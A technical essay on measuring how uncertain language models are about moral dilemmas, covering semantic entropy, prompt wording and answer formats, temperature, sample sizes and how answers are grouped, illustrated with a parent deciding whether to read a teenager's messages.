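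More recently, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) questioned whether answers are needed for this purpose. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, they point out that answers can understate ambiguity, because a model that knows little may give the same guess under every reading of a question. Answers can also overstate it, because a model may respond differently to two clarifications that mean the same thing. Their method generates clarifications instead of answers, groups the ones with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

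Across three benchmarks, this method had an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the strongest answer-based method. Both scores are low. The improvement came mainly from questions about images and databases, and on AmbigQA the best methods of each kind were almost tied (0.670 and 0.667). This method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than answer-based methods.

For the parent's question, the four equally likely situations have an entropy of 2 bits whatever verdicts the model gives. This number measures how incomplete the question is. The 0.55 bits measure how much the missing facts change the model's verdict, which is usually what we want to know about a moral question. But if this second number were zero, we could not tell whether the model had judged age and evidence to be irrelevant or had just ignored them.

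Nahum and colleagues also describe latent ambiguity, in which different readings of a question have the same answer for now. The same building may be the world's tallest whether we measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer to a follow-up question could depend on which was meant. Similarly, reading the messages might be permissible whether the child is thirteen or seventeen, while the age still affects how long the parent may keep reading them.

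### The same question in different words

Even when a prompt states every relevant fact, its wording can change the model's verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of this kind, which uses MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two actions. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are high-ambiguity scenarios with no clearly better action, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

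The researchers put the scenarios to 28 models using three templates. One asked the model to answer A or B, one asked it to repeat the action it would take, and one asked for a yes or no on whether it preferred one action to the other. Each template appeared with the actions in both orders, which made six question forms. At temperature 1, they drew ten samples per form for each high-ambiguity scenario and five for each low-ambiguity one. They then defined three measures:

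- **Action entropy** is the entropy of the model's choices under a single question form.
- **Marginal action entropy** is the entropy of the choices after averaging their shares over all six forms.
- **Question-form consistency** is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each form's shares and the overall average. It equals 1 when every form gives the same shares.

With equal weight on each form, it follows from these definitions that

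marginal action entropy = average action entropy + (1 − question-form consistency)

This is the same split as before, with wordings in place of facts. Suppose two imaginary models are deciding whether to read the teenager's messages. Model A always picks whichever action comes first in the prompt, while Model B picks at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing "read", when it comes first | 100% | 50% |
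| Share choosing "read", when it comes last | 0% | 50% |
| Average action entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Question-form consistency | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal action entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Anyone who asked Model A the question sixty times in a single form would get the same answer every time. The problem shows up in the marginal entropy, but this is the same for both models, so we need its two parts to tell them apart.

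Scherrer and colleagues found real models close to each pattern. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under each form, but their choices changed with the order of the options and the template. Several small models from Google and BigScience were consistent across forms but uncertain under each one. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, though a group that included GPT-4 had an average marginal entropy of 0.7 bits, equivalent to roughly an 80–20 split.

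Later models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, using the same six forms and 60 samples per scenario. The median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 0.5 for 19 of the models, and for most providers the newer releases tended to have medians below 0.25.

They also changed the scenarios by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describing suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. Most of these changes made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Only the family member changes the facts of the case, while the other two changes mainly affect emphasis. Clarified versions of a dilemma should therefore differ in their facts but keep the same tone, or the spread in answers will partly reflect vivid writing.

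Wording still has large effects on some recent models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials, asking in some whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed it. On Huang's scale, a model that always answers "no" to both questions scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" to both scores +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" in the prompt. (Huang flags this figure because the set of usable replies was incomplete.)

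An average so close to −1 is possible only if the model almost always gives the same answer to a given wording. Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would get a consistent "no" and might take it for disapproval. Huang attributes −0.70 of the score to the word itself and −0.21 to its position. Reversing the options to put "no" first would therefore remove only part of the effect, leaving a score of −0.49.

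Comparing yes-or-no answers to opposite questions can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, scored only −0.08 on this comparison. But when Huang labelled the answers A and B, the model tended to pick whichever one affirmed the question, approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. This preference measured +0.42. A yes-or-no format can hide it because the format doesn't separate a preference for affirming the question from a preference for or against the word "yes".

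Consistency across wordings is desirable, but it does not make a verdict sound. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained on its own rewards to argue about moral questions. On high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs before the training and 6.6% after. Yet in a separate test of personal conflicts, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%) and accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

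A rewording must also leave the moral question unchanged. "Would you read the messages?", "Is it permissible to read them?" and "Should the parent read them?" are three different questions, and a model can say without contradiction that reading the messages is permissible and that it would not read them. Edits such as adding one morally irrelevant sentence, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes to dilemmas from Reddit, are less likely to change the question.

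### Which answers the prompt allows

The format of the answer affects the entropy too. Suppose a model's settled view is that the parent should talk to the teenager before doing anything else. Its answers might look like this:

| Format | Ten answers | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" or "wrong" | 5 "permissible", 5 "wrong" | 1 |
| The same, with "undecided" added | 9 "undecided", 1 "permissible" | 0.47 |
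| Free advice | 10 "talk to the teenager first" | 0 |

A forced choice measures how a model divides its answers when it has to pick one of the listed options. An even split may mean that the model finds the considerations balanced, or that neither option fits its view. The format makes models easy to score and compare, but it removes most ways of expressing doubt. For instance, Scherrer and colleagues told models not to begin their answers with "I cannot". If a model still gave no valid answer under some question form, they recorded a probability of 0.5, which has the same entropy as an even split between the two actions.

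The order of the verdict and the reasoning also matters. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) required the model to agree or disagree before giving its reasoning, and so measured its immediate stance. If the model reasons first, as in self-consistency voting, the samples measure the verdicts it reaches after working through the case.

A two-option question may also leave out the best options. In an experiment with human participants, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared two-option dilemmas with versions that added a compromise and a reframed alternative. The parent, for example, might compromise by checking the messages with the teenager's knowledge. If a prompt leaves out that option, we can't tell from unanimous or evenly split answers whether the model would have recommended it.

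Adding "undecided" as an option lets a model's answers express doubt directly, but entropy doesn't capture that doubt. Ten "undecided" answers have an entropy of zero, the same as ten "wrong" answers. Entropy measures only how consistent the answers are, so researchers should report the share of "undecided" answers alongside it.

Models may also rarely choose "undecided" when it is offered. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models rarely chose a coin flip when it was available, whereas people often showed indecision. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision. A model's use of "undecided" therefore depends partly on its training, and if a model doesn't choose it, that is only weak evidence that the model has no doubts.

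In the two-option part of that study, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of responses. Eight models that answered each case 60 times did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of responses. Some of this gap would remain even if every person were as consistent as the models, because the human figure combines the views of different people, while each model's figure comes from repeated answers by one model.

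Free-form advice is closest to what a parent would receive. The model can propose an alternative, attach conditions or ask for the teenager's age, and the score measures how consistently it makes the same recommendation. The score also depends on the rule for grouping answers, including how it counts hedged ones. When the advice includes a clear decision between two known courses of action, extracting that decision seems reliable. Huang had models state their decisions in free text and used two other models from different families to classify them. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The results also correlated well with the models' separate numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87).

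### A procedure for the parent's question

The two kinds of variation need separate reports because they call for opposite judgements. A verdict that changes with the teenager's age may show good moral sense, but one that changes with the order of the options shows a fault in the measurement or the model. A workable procedure is:

1. **State the facts.** List the missing facts that could change the verdict and write a version for each plausible combination, in the same neutral tone.
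2. **Choose one answer format.** Use it throughout, and if it includes "undecided", report how often the model gives that answer.
3. **Vary the wording and the order.** Put each version in several forms that ask the same moral question, with the options in both orders. Include the opposite question, with neutral labels such as A and B for the answers.
4. **Sample equally.** Draw the same number of answers from every form, starting a new conversation each time. Four versions, six forms and ten samples make 240 answers.
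5. **Report both spreads.** For each version, give the average entropy within a wording and the spread between wordings, and then compare the verdicts across versions. Small spreads between wordings can arise by chance. With six forms and ten samples each, a model that truly splits evenly under every form will still show about 0.06 bits on average.

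## Choosing the temperature and the number of samples

After fixing the facts, the wording and the answer format, researchers still have to choose the temperature and the number of samples. Either choice can change the verdict entropy even when the model stays the same. For factual questions, researchers choose the settings that best separate right answers from wrong ones, but nobody can run that check on the parent's question.

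### Temperature and a one-word verdict

At each step a language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The sampling software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T)

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division has no effect. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between the logits and favour the most likely token, and higher temperatures narrow the gaps. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so sampling becomes greedy decoding. As T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

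We don't need the logits to see what a change of temperature does. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show, raising the probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model must answer yes or no about the parent's secret reading, and it answers "yes" 75% of the time at T = 1, which is odds of 3 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so they become 9 to 1 at T = 0.5 and √3 to 1, or about 1.7 to 1, at T = 2.

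| Temperature | Odds of "yes" | Share of "yes" | Verdict entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% | 0.95 |

For this model and question, we can get any entropy between 0 and 1 bit by changing the temperature. A reader who saw only the entropies might therefore think that they came from three models with different degrees of doubt.

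For a single choice like this one, Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy never falls as the temperature rises, and that the most likely answer stays the same. The formula also implies that temperature can't change which of two dilemmas has the higher entropy if there are only two verdicts, but it can if there are three. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives the three verdicts probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one dilemma and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on another. The entropies are 1 and 1.37 bits, so the model seems less certain about the second dilemma. At T = 0.5 they are 1 and 0.87 bits, so it seems less certain about the first.

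Top-p matters as well as temperature. It limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.92, a top-p of 0.9 removes "no" altogether. Defaults differ between models, so leaving them unchanged doesn't make the models comparable. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early study of sampling-based uncertainty, ran most of its models at temperature 1 and top-p 1, but the defaults for LLaMA 2 were temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. Some providers don't let users change the temperature of their reasoning models, so it helps to check a model's documentation before planning a study.

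If the verdict is a single token and comes first, sampling may be unnecessary, because some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo et al., 2025) reports that these probabilities are typically for T = 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. Someone who gets 0.75 for "yes" can therefore calculate every row of the table. But computing semantic entropy from these probabilities, instead of by counting verdicts, can mix two temperatures, because the answers may have been sampled at a different one.

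### When the model reasons before its verdict

The formula is exact only if the model picks the verdict in one step. If it writes out its reasoning first, the temperature applies to every token of that reasoning too, so changing the temperature also changes which arguments the model considers.

Imagine a model that at T = 1 starts with the teenager's safety 60% of the time and with privacy 40% of the time. When it starts with safety, it concludes "permissible" 60% of the time and "wrong" otherwise. When it starts with privacy, it always concludes "wrong". If we treat each of these two choices as a single token, the formula gives:

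| Temperature | Share of "permissible" | Verdict entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.88 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increases the entropy here, and lowering it further reverses the majority verdict. Greedy decoding always returns "permissible", which the model gives in only about a third of its samples at T = 1. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which entropy also falls as temperature rises over part of its range. They leave open how much this matters for real models.

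Temperature may have the most effect early in an answer. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, finds that for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a multiple-choice exam, the average entropy of the next token falls as the answer gets longer. Most of the randomness therefore comes early, when a model answering a moral question might be choosing which consideration to discuss first. Yang also argues that alignment training and chain-of-thought reasoning make a model's output less sensitive to sampling settings, so changing the temperature may have little effect on a recent model.

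Temperature can also have an irregular effect on reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) predicts whether an answer is right by checking if the model's entropy changes steadily in one direction over its reasoning steps. Answers that met this condition were more often correct, by 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 problems at each temperature, some of this variation is probably chance, but it gives no simple rule for adjusting results from one temperature to another.

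We also can't replace sampling by reading the probability of the verdict token at the end of one chain of reasoning, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the label probabilities of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1. Sampling many complete responses and averaging them moved some of those probabilities towards the middle. To learn how temperature affects a reasoning model's verdicts, we therefore have to sample complete answers at more than one temperature.

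### How factual studies choose a temperature

In the paper that introduced semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues tried several temperatures and got the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. They explain this as a compromise, because higher temperatures give more varied answers, which cover more of the meanings the model might express, while lower temperatures give more accurate ones. But a year later Farquhar, a co-author of that paper, and his colleagues used temperature 1 and ten samples.

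Those later settings became a common default. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested them on function-calling, in which a model writes commands for other software, for example to transfer money. Averaged over eight models, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.09, depending on the task. Raising it to 1.5 increased the AUROC by up to 0.04, but higher temperatures tended to undo the gain. The models gave most tokens a high probability (0.97 on average, against 0.71 on a set of factual questions), so many of their samples at T = 1 were equivalent. When a recent model is forced to give a moral verdict, its token probabilities and samples may resemble those for function calls more than those for trivia answers.

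The best temperature also varies within a single type of task. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Temperature* that semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that an optimised temperature consistently beat the usual fixed choices of 0.5 and 1.0.

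Low temperatures weaken any method that depends on disagreement, because they make samples agree more often. In *HACK* (2025), a study of confident errors, Mistral models gave more wrong answers with high certainty at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. By the arithmetic of the yes-or-no example, a model that says "yes" to one dilemma 75% of the time and to another 90% of the time at T = 1 will say "yes" 90% and 99% of the time at T = 0.5. Ten samples will then be unanimous about a third of the time on the first dilemma and almost nine times in ten on the second, so both will often get an uncertainty score of zero.

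All these studies needed labelled answers to find the best temperature. That includes the content moderation study mentioned above, which found its best results between 0.7 and 1.0. Like moral questions, moderation involves judgements about conduct, but its answers can be checked against a written policy. One could tune the temperature on moral cases that almost everyone agrees on, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. But the best temperature for the same model already differs between trivia and arithmetic, so I see little reason to expect it to be the same for easy and contested moral cases.

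Another option is to choose the temperature at which the model's answers best match the spread of human opinion. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on subjective tasks with the distribution of annotators' answers, at temperatures near 0, 0.8 and 2.0. However, the temperature at which the model most resembles those annotators is not necessarily the one at which entropy best measures the model's uncertainty.

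### Choosing without an answer key

The simplest policy is to fix T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled and makes results easier to compare with Scherrer and colleagues' study of moral scenarios, which also used it. People sometimes call this the model's own distribution, which is a fair description of the output but doesn't make T = 1 the correct measure of doubt. Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning both make calibration worse. A parent may also be using a product that runs at a different temperature, where the verdicts split differently.

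A second policy is to report the verdict shares at several temperatures. For a model that reasons first, this would reveal a reversal like the one in the imaginary example. It adds nothing for a one-token verdict, because the formula already gives the whole curve from the shares at T = 1. It also multiplies the number of answers needed: the procedure in the previous section takes 240 for one dilemma, so four temperatures would take 960. If the shares change with temperature, the researcher still has to decide which temperatures to rely on.

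Cecere and colleagues propose a third policy, Monte Carlo Temperature, which draws each sample at a different temperature. They took one answer at each of five temperatures spaced evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 and computed the usual uncertainty scores from the five answers. On four models and four sets of questions, they compared this method with the best fixed temperature for each combination, which they could identify only from the test results. On average, the mixed temperatures fell short of the best fixed temperature by 3.77%. A single temperature chosen for its average performance on other models and datasets fell short by 5.34%, and a randomly chosen one by 5.85%.

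Mixing temperatures is attractive for moral questions because nobody has to tune anything. But the range from 0.1 to 1.0 is itself a choice, and the evidence that the method works consists of AUROCs on questions with known answers. The resulting number is also hard to interpret. For the model that says "yes" 75% of the time at T = 1, the five temperatures give shares from 75% to almost 100%, with an average of 88%. A fixed temperature of 0.55 gives the same share, so the mixture behaves mostly like a model sampled at that temperature. All five answers would be "yes" 51% of the time, compared with 24% if all five came from T = 1. Mixing temperatures may be a sensible way to rank trivia answers when the best setting is unknown, but for a single dilemma it makes agreement more likely and hides how much of that agreement comes from the low temperatures.

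I therefore prefer to use T = 1 for the main result and, if the model reasons first, to repeat at least part of the sampling at T = 0.5. If the majority verdict differs between the two temperatures, I would report the difference as part of the main result.

### How many samples one dilemma needs

Studies of factual questions suggest that a few samples are enough. Kuhn and colleagues say that fewer than 20 often suffice. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number of samples from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, while increasing it from ten to 30 raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples did no better than 30. These results measure how well a score ranks hundreds of questions, where luck on one question tends to cancel out luck on another. That doesn't happen when a person asks a single question, such as the one about the parent and the teenager.

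If a model answers "yes" 75% of the time, ten samples will all be "yes" with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056. If it answers "yes" 90% of the time, the probability is 0.35, so ten unanimous samples are common even for a model that gives the opposite verdict one time in ten.

If all n answers agree, the lower end of the standard exact 95% confidence interval for that verdict's share is 0.025 raised to the power 1/n. With two possible verdicts, that share also gives the highest entropy compatible with the samples.

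| Unanimous samples | Lowest compatible share | Highest compatible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.22 |

It takes 36 unanimous answers to rule out a share below 90% with 95% confidence, and 368 to rule out one below 99%. Estimates from divided samples are no more precise. If seven of ten answers are "permissible", the interval for that verdict's share runs from 35% to 93%, so we can't be confident that it is the model's majority verdict. If 35 of 50 answers are "permissible", the interval is 55% to 82%, which is just enough to conclude that it is.

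### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Entropy estimates from small samples are noisy, and on average they are too low. Suppose a model is evenly divided between two verdicts, so its true entropy is 1 bit, and we draw two samples. Half the time the samples agree and we calculate 0 bits, and the other half they differ and we calculate 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, because no pair of samples can give an estimate above 1 bit to offset the low ones.

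Entropy calculated from a small number of samples is too low on average, and the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. If a model gives one answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the entropy calculated from ten samples averages 0.73 bits, while the true value is 0.81. For a 90/10 split, the figures are 0.38 and 0.47. The error is larger when there are many possible answers, because a small set of samples misses the rare ones.

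McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tackle this by estimating how many groups of answers the samples have missed. They borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. The clue is the number of groups that appear only once. If many groups do, there are probably more that have not appeared at all. With n samples and f₁ groups seen once, the estimated coverage is

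C = 1 − f₁ / n

and dividing the number of observed groups by C gives an estimate of the total. An existing correction from ecology then adjusts the entropy:

H = −Σ C p log₂(C p) / [1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ]

Multiplying each observed share p by C reserves some probability for groups that have not appeared. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare groups observed, to make up for similar ones the samples missed.

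Suppose ten pieces of free-form advice to the parent fall into groups of seven, two and one. One group contains a single answer, so C is 0.9 and the estimated number of groups is 3.3. The correction raises the entropy estimate from 1.16 bits to 1.45. McCabe and colleagues also estimate the number of groups from how strongly the answers imply one another, and use the larger of the two estimates. They compared ten-sample entropy estimates with a reference value from 100 samples, for five models on four datasets. Their version had a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected formula in all 20 combinations. For Gemma 2 9B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64 to 0.78.

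Correcting the entropy for estimated coverage improves the estimate for free-form advice, where the model might make a recommendation that has not yet appeared. It is less useful when the prompt offers a fixed list of verdicts, since we already know how many there are. The basic correction also has no effect when all ten answers agree, which is the case that causes the most trouble with moral verdicts. No group appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero. Only the interval shows how much the model's answers could still vary after ten matching samples.

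### Six repeats in a debate study

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured where four models stood on subjective questions before asking them to debate. They started with 300 questions, 200 of them from MoralChoice, and told the models to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. To measure consistency, they asked each question six times and sorted the answers into three categories, one for each of the two stances and one for refusals to take a clear position. They report entropy in nats, so the maximum for three categories is 1.10.

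| Model | Average entropy (nats) | Highest entropy (nats) | Split that gives the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0124 | 0.4506 | 5–1 |
| o3 | 0.0207 | 1.0114 | 3–2–1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0119 | 0.6365 | 4–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0106 | 0.6365 | 4–2 |

The splits in the last column can be calculated from the entropies, because six answers can produce only a few different values. The smallest value above zero is 0.4506, which occurs when five answers agree and one differs. This is also GPT-4o's highest entropy, so its answers split five to one on every question where they weren't all the same.

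This also lets us work out how many questions the averages cover. Carro and colleagues discarded every question on which any model changed its stance when they paraphrased it, which left 145. Four questions at 0.4506 and 141 at zero average 0.0124, which is the figure reported for GPT-4o. With 300 questions, no whole number at 0.4506 and the rest at zero gives that average. The averages therefore seem to cover only the 145 questions that passed the consistency test, and they probably make the models look more consistent than they were on the full set.

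The evidence of consistency is strong for those 145 questions taken together. On this reconstruction, GPT-4o gave 4 dissenting answers out of 870, and its six answers matched on 97% of the questions. If the true share of answers taking the usual stance had been 90% on every question, all six would have matched on only about 53% of them. The evidence for any one question is weak, because six matching answers are compatible with a true share as low as 54%. A claim that GPT-4o is certain about a single dilemma from this set, such as one about privacy, would therefore rely on its answers to the other 144 questions.

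The comparison between models is even weaker. Carro and colleagues ran each model at its default settings, so differences in temperature could explain some of the differences in entropy. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash is only 0.0013 nats per question. Over all 145 questions, that adds up to about 0.19 nats, which is less than the 0.45 nats from a single question whose answers split five to one.

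### What to report

Anyone who publishes a verdict entropy should give the raw counts, because readers can recalculate every other measure from them. Readers also need the temperature, the top-p setting, whether the model reasoned before answering, and the exact model version. It also helps to say if the provider hides or fixes a setting.

A report should give an interval for each verdict's share. If one version of the parent's case gets 60 answers, ten for each of six wordings, and 42 are "permissible" and 18 "wrong", a useful report would be: "At temperature 1 and top-p 1, with reasoning, 42 of 60 answers were 'permissible' (70%, 95% interval 57% to 81%). Verdict entropy was 0.88 bits (0.70 to 0.99)." The entropy interval comes from putting the two ends of the share's interval into the entropy formula. This works because there are two verdicts and both ends are above 50%. If the share's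 interval included 50%, the upper end for entropy would be 1 bit.

The interval reflects only sampling variation for those six wordings at that temperature. New wordings or a different temperature could move the share outside it, so researchers should report the counts for each wording and any results at a second temperature alongside the total. For free-form advice, they should report both the corrected and uncorrected entropy, along with the number of groups that appeared only once.

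## Deciding which moral answers count as the same

A count such as "42 of 60 answers were 'permissible'" depends on a grouping rule for which sampled answers count as the same. Technical papers call this step clustering. The rule is trivial if the prompt allows only "permissible" or "wrong". If the model gives advice in its own words, someone has to decide where an answer like "only after asking the teenager first" belongs, and that decision can more than double the entropy.

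The researcher also supplies the rule for deciding which answers count as the same. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, points out that this rule is the only part of a meaning-based measure that lies outside the model. The survey ties an answer's meaning to the task, so when the task is to make a decision, the meaning is the action chosen in the answer. On this view, we have to specify what two pieces of advice are for before we can say whether they mean the same thing.

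### Why entailment strains on moral answers

Semantic entropy puts two answers in one group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test because both make the same single claim. Advice to the parent usually makes several claims. One answer may say that reading the messages is permissible, that a life matters more than privacy, that this holds only if the warning signs are serious, and that reasonable people disagree. Another answer entails this one only if it makes or implies all four claims. "Yes, because life outweighs privacy" and "Yes, because parents are responsible for minors" therefore don't entail each other, although a parent would do the same thing after reading either.

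Hedges also make answers harder to group. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often began with qualifications, for example that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution or that the model has no personal preferences. Strictly, an answer with such a preface entails the same answer without it, but not the reverse, so the two belong in separate groups. In practice, an entailment model may group them together anyway. It could also wrongly group two contrary verdicts because they share a long preface.

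These judgements are imperfect even on short factual answers. McCabe and colleagues compared them with one person's groupings of 100 answers to each of 131 questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The two entailment methods they tried agreed with that person on 80% to 89% of pairs of answers. Longer answers also tend to fall into more groups. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and number of groups for Llama 3.1 8B on a reading-comprehension dataset. If ten long answers all argued for "yes" in different ways and each landed in a separate group, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible score for ten answers.

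Comparing only the verdict extracted from each answer avoids most of the difficulty of deciding whether two answers match. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) uses this approach for multiple-choice questions, counting two answers as the same if they select the same option, whatever their reasoning. On moral questions, it is still hard to classify answers that don't fit any of the listed options.

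### Ten answers and four entropies

Suppose we ask a model ten times whether the parent may secretly read the teenager's messages. Four answers are yes on the grounds that life outweighs privacy, and two are yes on the grounds that parents are responsible for minors. Two are "only after asking the teenager first", and two are no.

| Grouping rule | Split | Entropy (bits) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
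| Conditional answers join "yes" | 8–2 | 0.72 | May the parent read the messages at all? |
| Conditional answers join "no" | 6–4 | 0.97 | May the parent read them secretly? |
| Conditional answers stand alone | 6–2–2 | 1.37 | Should the parent read, ask first or refrain? |
| The same, with "yes" divided by reason | 4–2–2–2 | 1.92 | What does the model recommend, and why? |

All four calculations are correct. The 6–4 split follows the wording of the question most closely, because a parent who asks first is no longer reading in secret. A researcher studying whether models' answers ever allow parents to see private messages would have good reason to use the 8–2 split.

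Dividing a group never lowers the entropy, and we can calculate exactly how much it adds:

entropy of the finer grouping = entropy of the coarser grouping + Σ (share of each coarse group × entropy inside it)

The six "yes" answers divide four to two by reason, a split with an entropy of 0.92 bits. They make up 0.6 of the sample, so dividing them raises the total by 0.55 bits, from 1.37 to 1.92. Those 0.55 bits measure disagreement about reasons among answers that agree on what to do. The parent may not care about this disagreement, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict the verdict on a nineteen-year-old, because the argument about minors would no longer apply.

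Groups based on reasons can also overlap. The classifier in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) could attach several labels to one answer's reasoning. If an answer mentions both the teenager's life and the parent's responsibility, it belongs in two groups, and the groups' shares add up to more than 1. The researcher then has to choose a main reason for each answer or treat every combination of reasons as its own group.

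The reasons a model gives may not even support its verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, 13% of the hand-coded responses gave reasoning that contradicted the stated decision. The study also used a coarser agree-or-disagree rule, which counted a model as endorsing an action if it agreed that someone should do it or disagreed that they should not. This rule overcounted endorsement by 38% compared with human coding into five classes. A language model used in place of the human coders also made errors, tending to code abstentions and hedges as verdicts for one side. It could miscode the two conditional answers about the teenager in the same way.

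### Dividing by the maximum entropy

Two groups allow at most 1 bit of entropy, three allow 1.58 and four allow 2. To compare groupings, we might therefore divide each entropy by its maximum. The result depends on which maximum we use:

| Split | Entropy (bits) | Divided by log₂ of the number of groups | Divided by log₂ of the number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
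| 6–2–2 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 4–2–2–2 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Dividing the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups moves the 6–4 split from third place to first. This ratio measures how evenly the answers fill the groups, regardless of how many groups there are, so it can fall when the answers become more varied. A 5–5 split scores 1, but if one answer changes to "undecided" and makes the split 5–4–1, the score drops to 0.86. To prevent this, we can divide by the maximum for all the verdicts the prompt allows, including those the model never gave. With three allowed verdicts, 5–5 scores 0.63 and 5–4–1 scores 0.86.

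*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples so that scores from different sample sizes are comparable. This keeps the original order of the four groupings, and it makes sense for open-ended answers, where each sample could form its own group. With a fixed list of verdicts, however, it makes scores from different sample sizes less comparable. An even split between two verdicts scores 0.30 with ten samples but 0.18 with fifty.

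### Doubt that the model states every time

Ten answers that say "both choices are defensible" have an entropy of zero under any of these rules, as do ten "undecided" answers. Verdict entropy does not measure doubt that the model expresses the same way every time.

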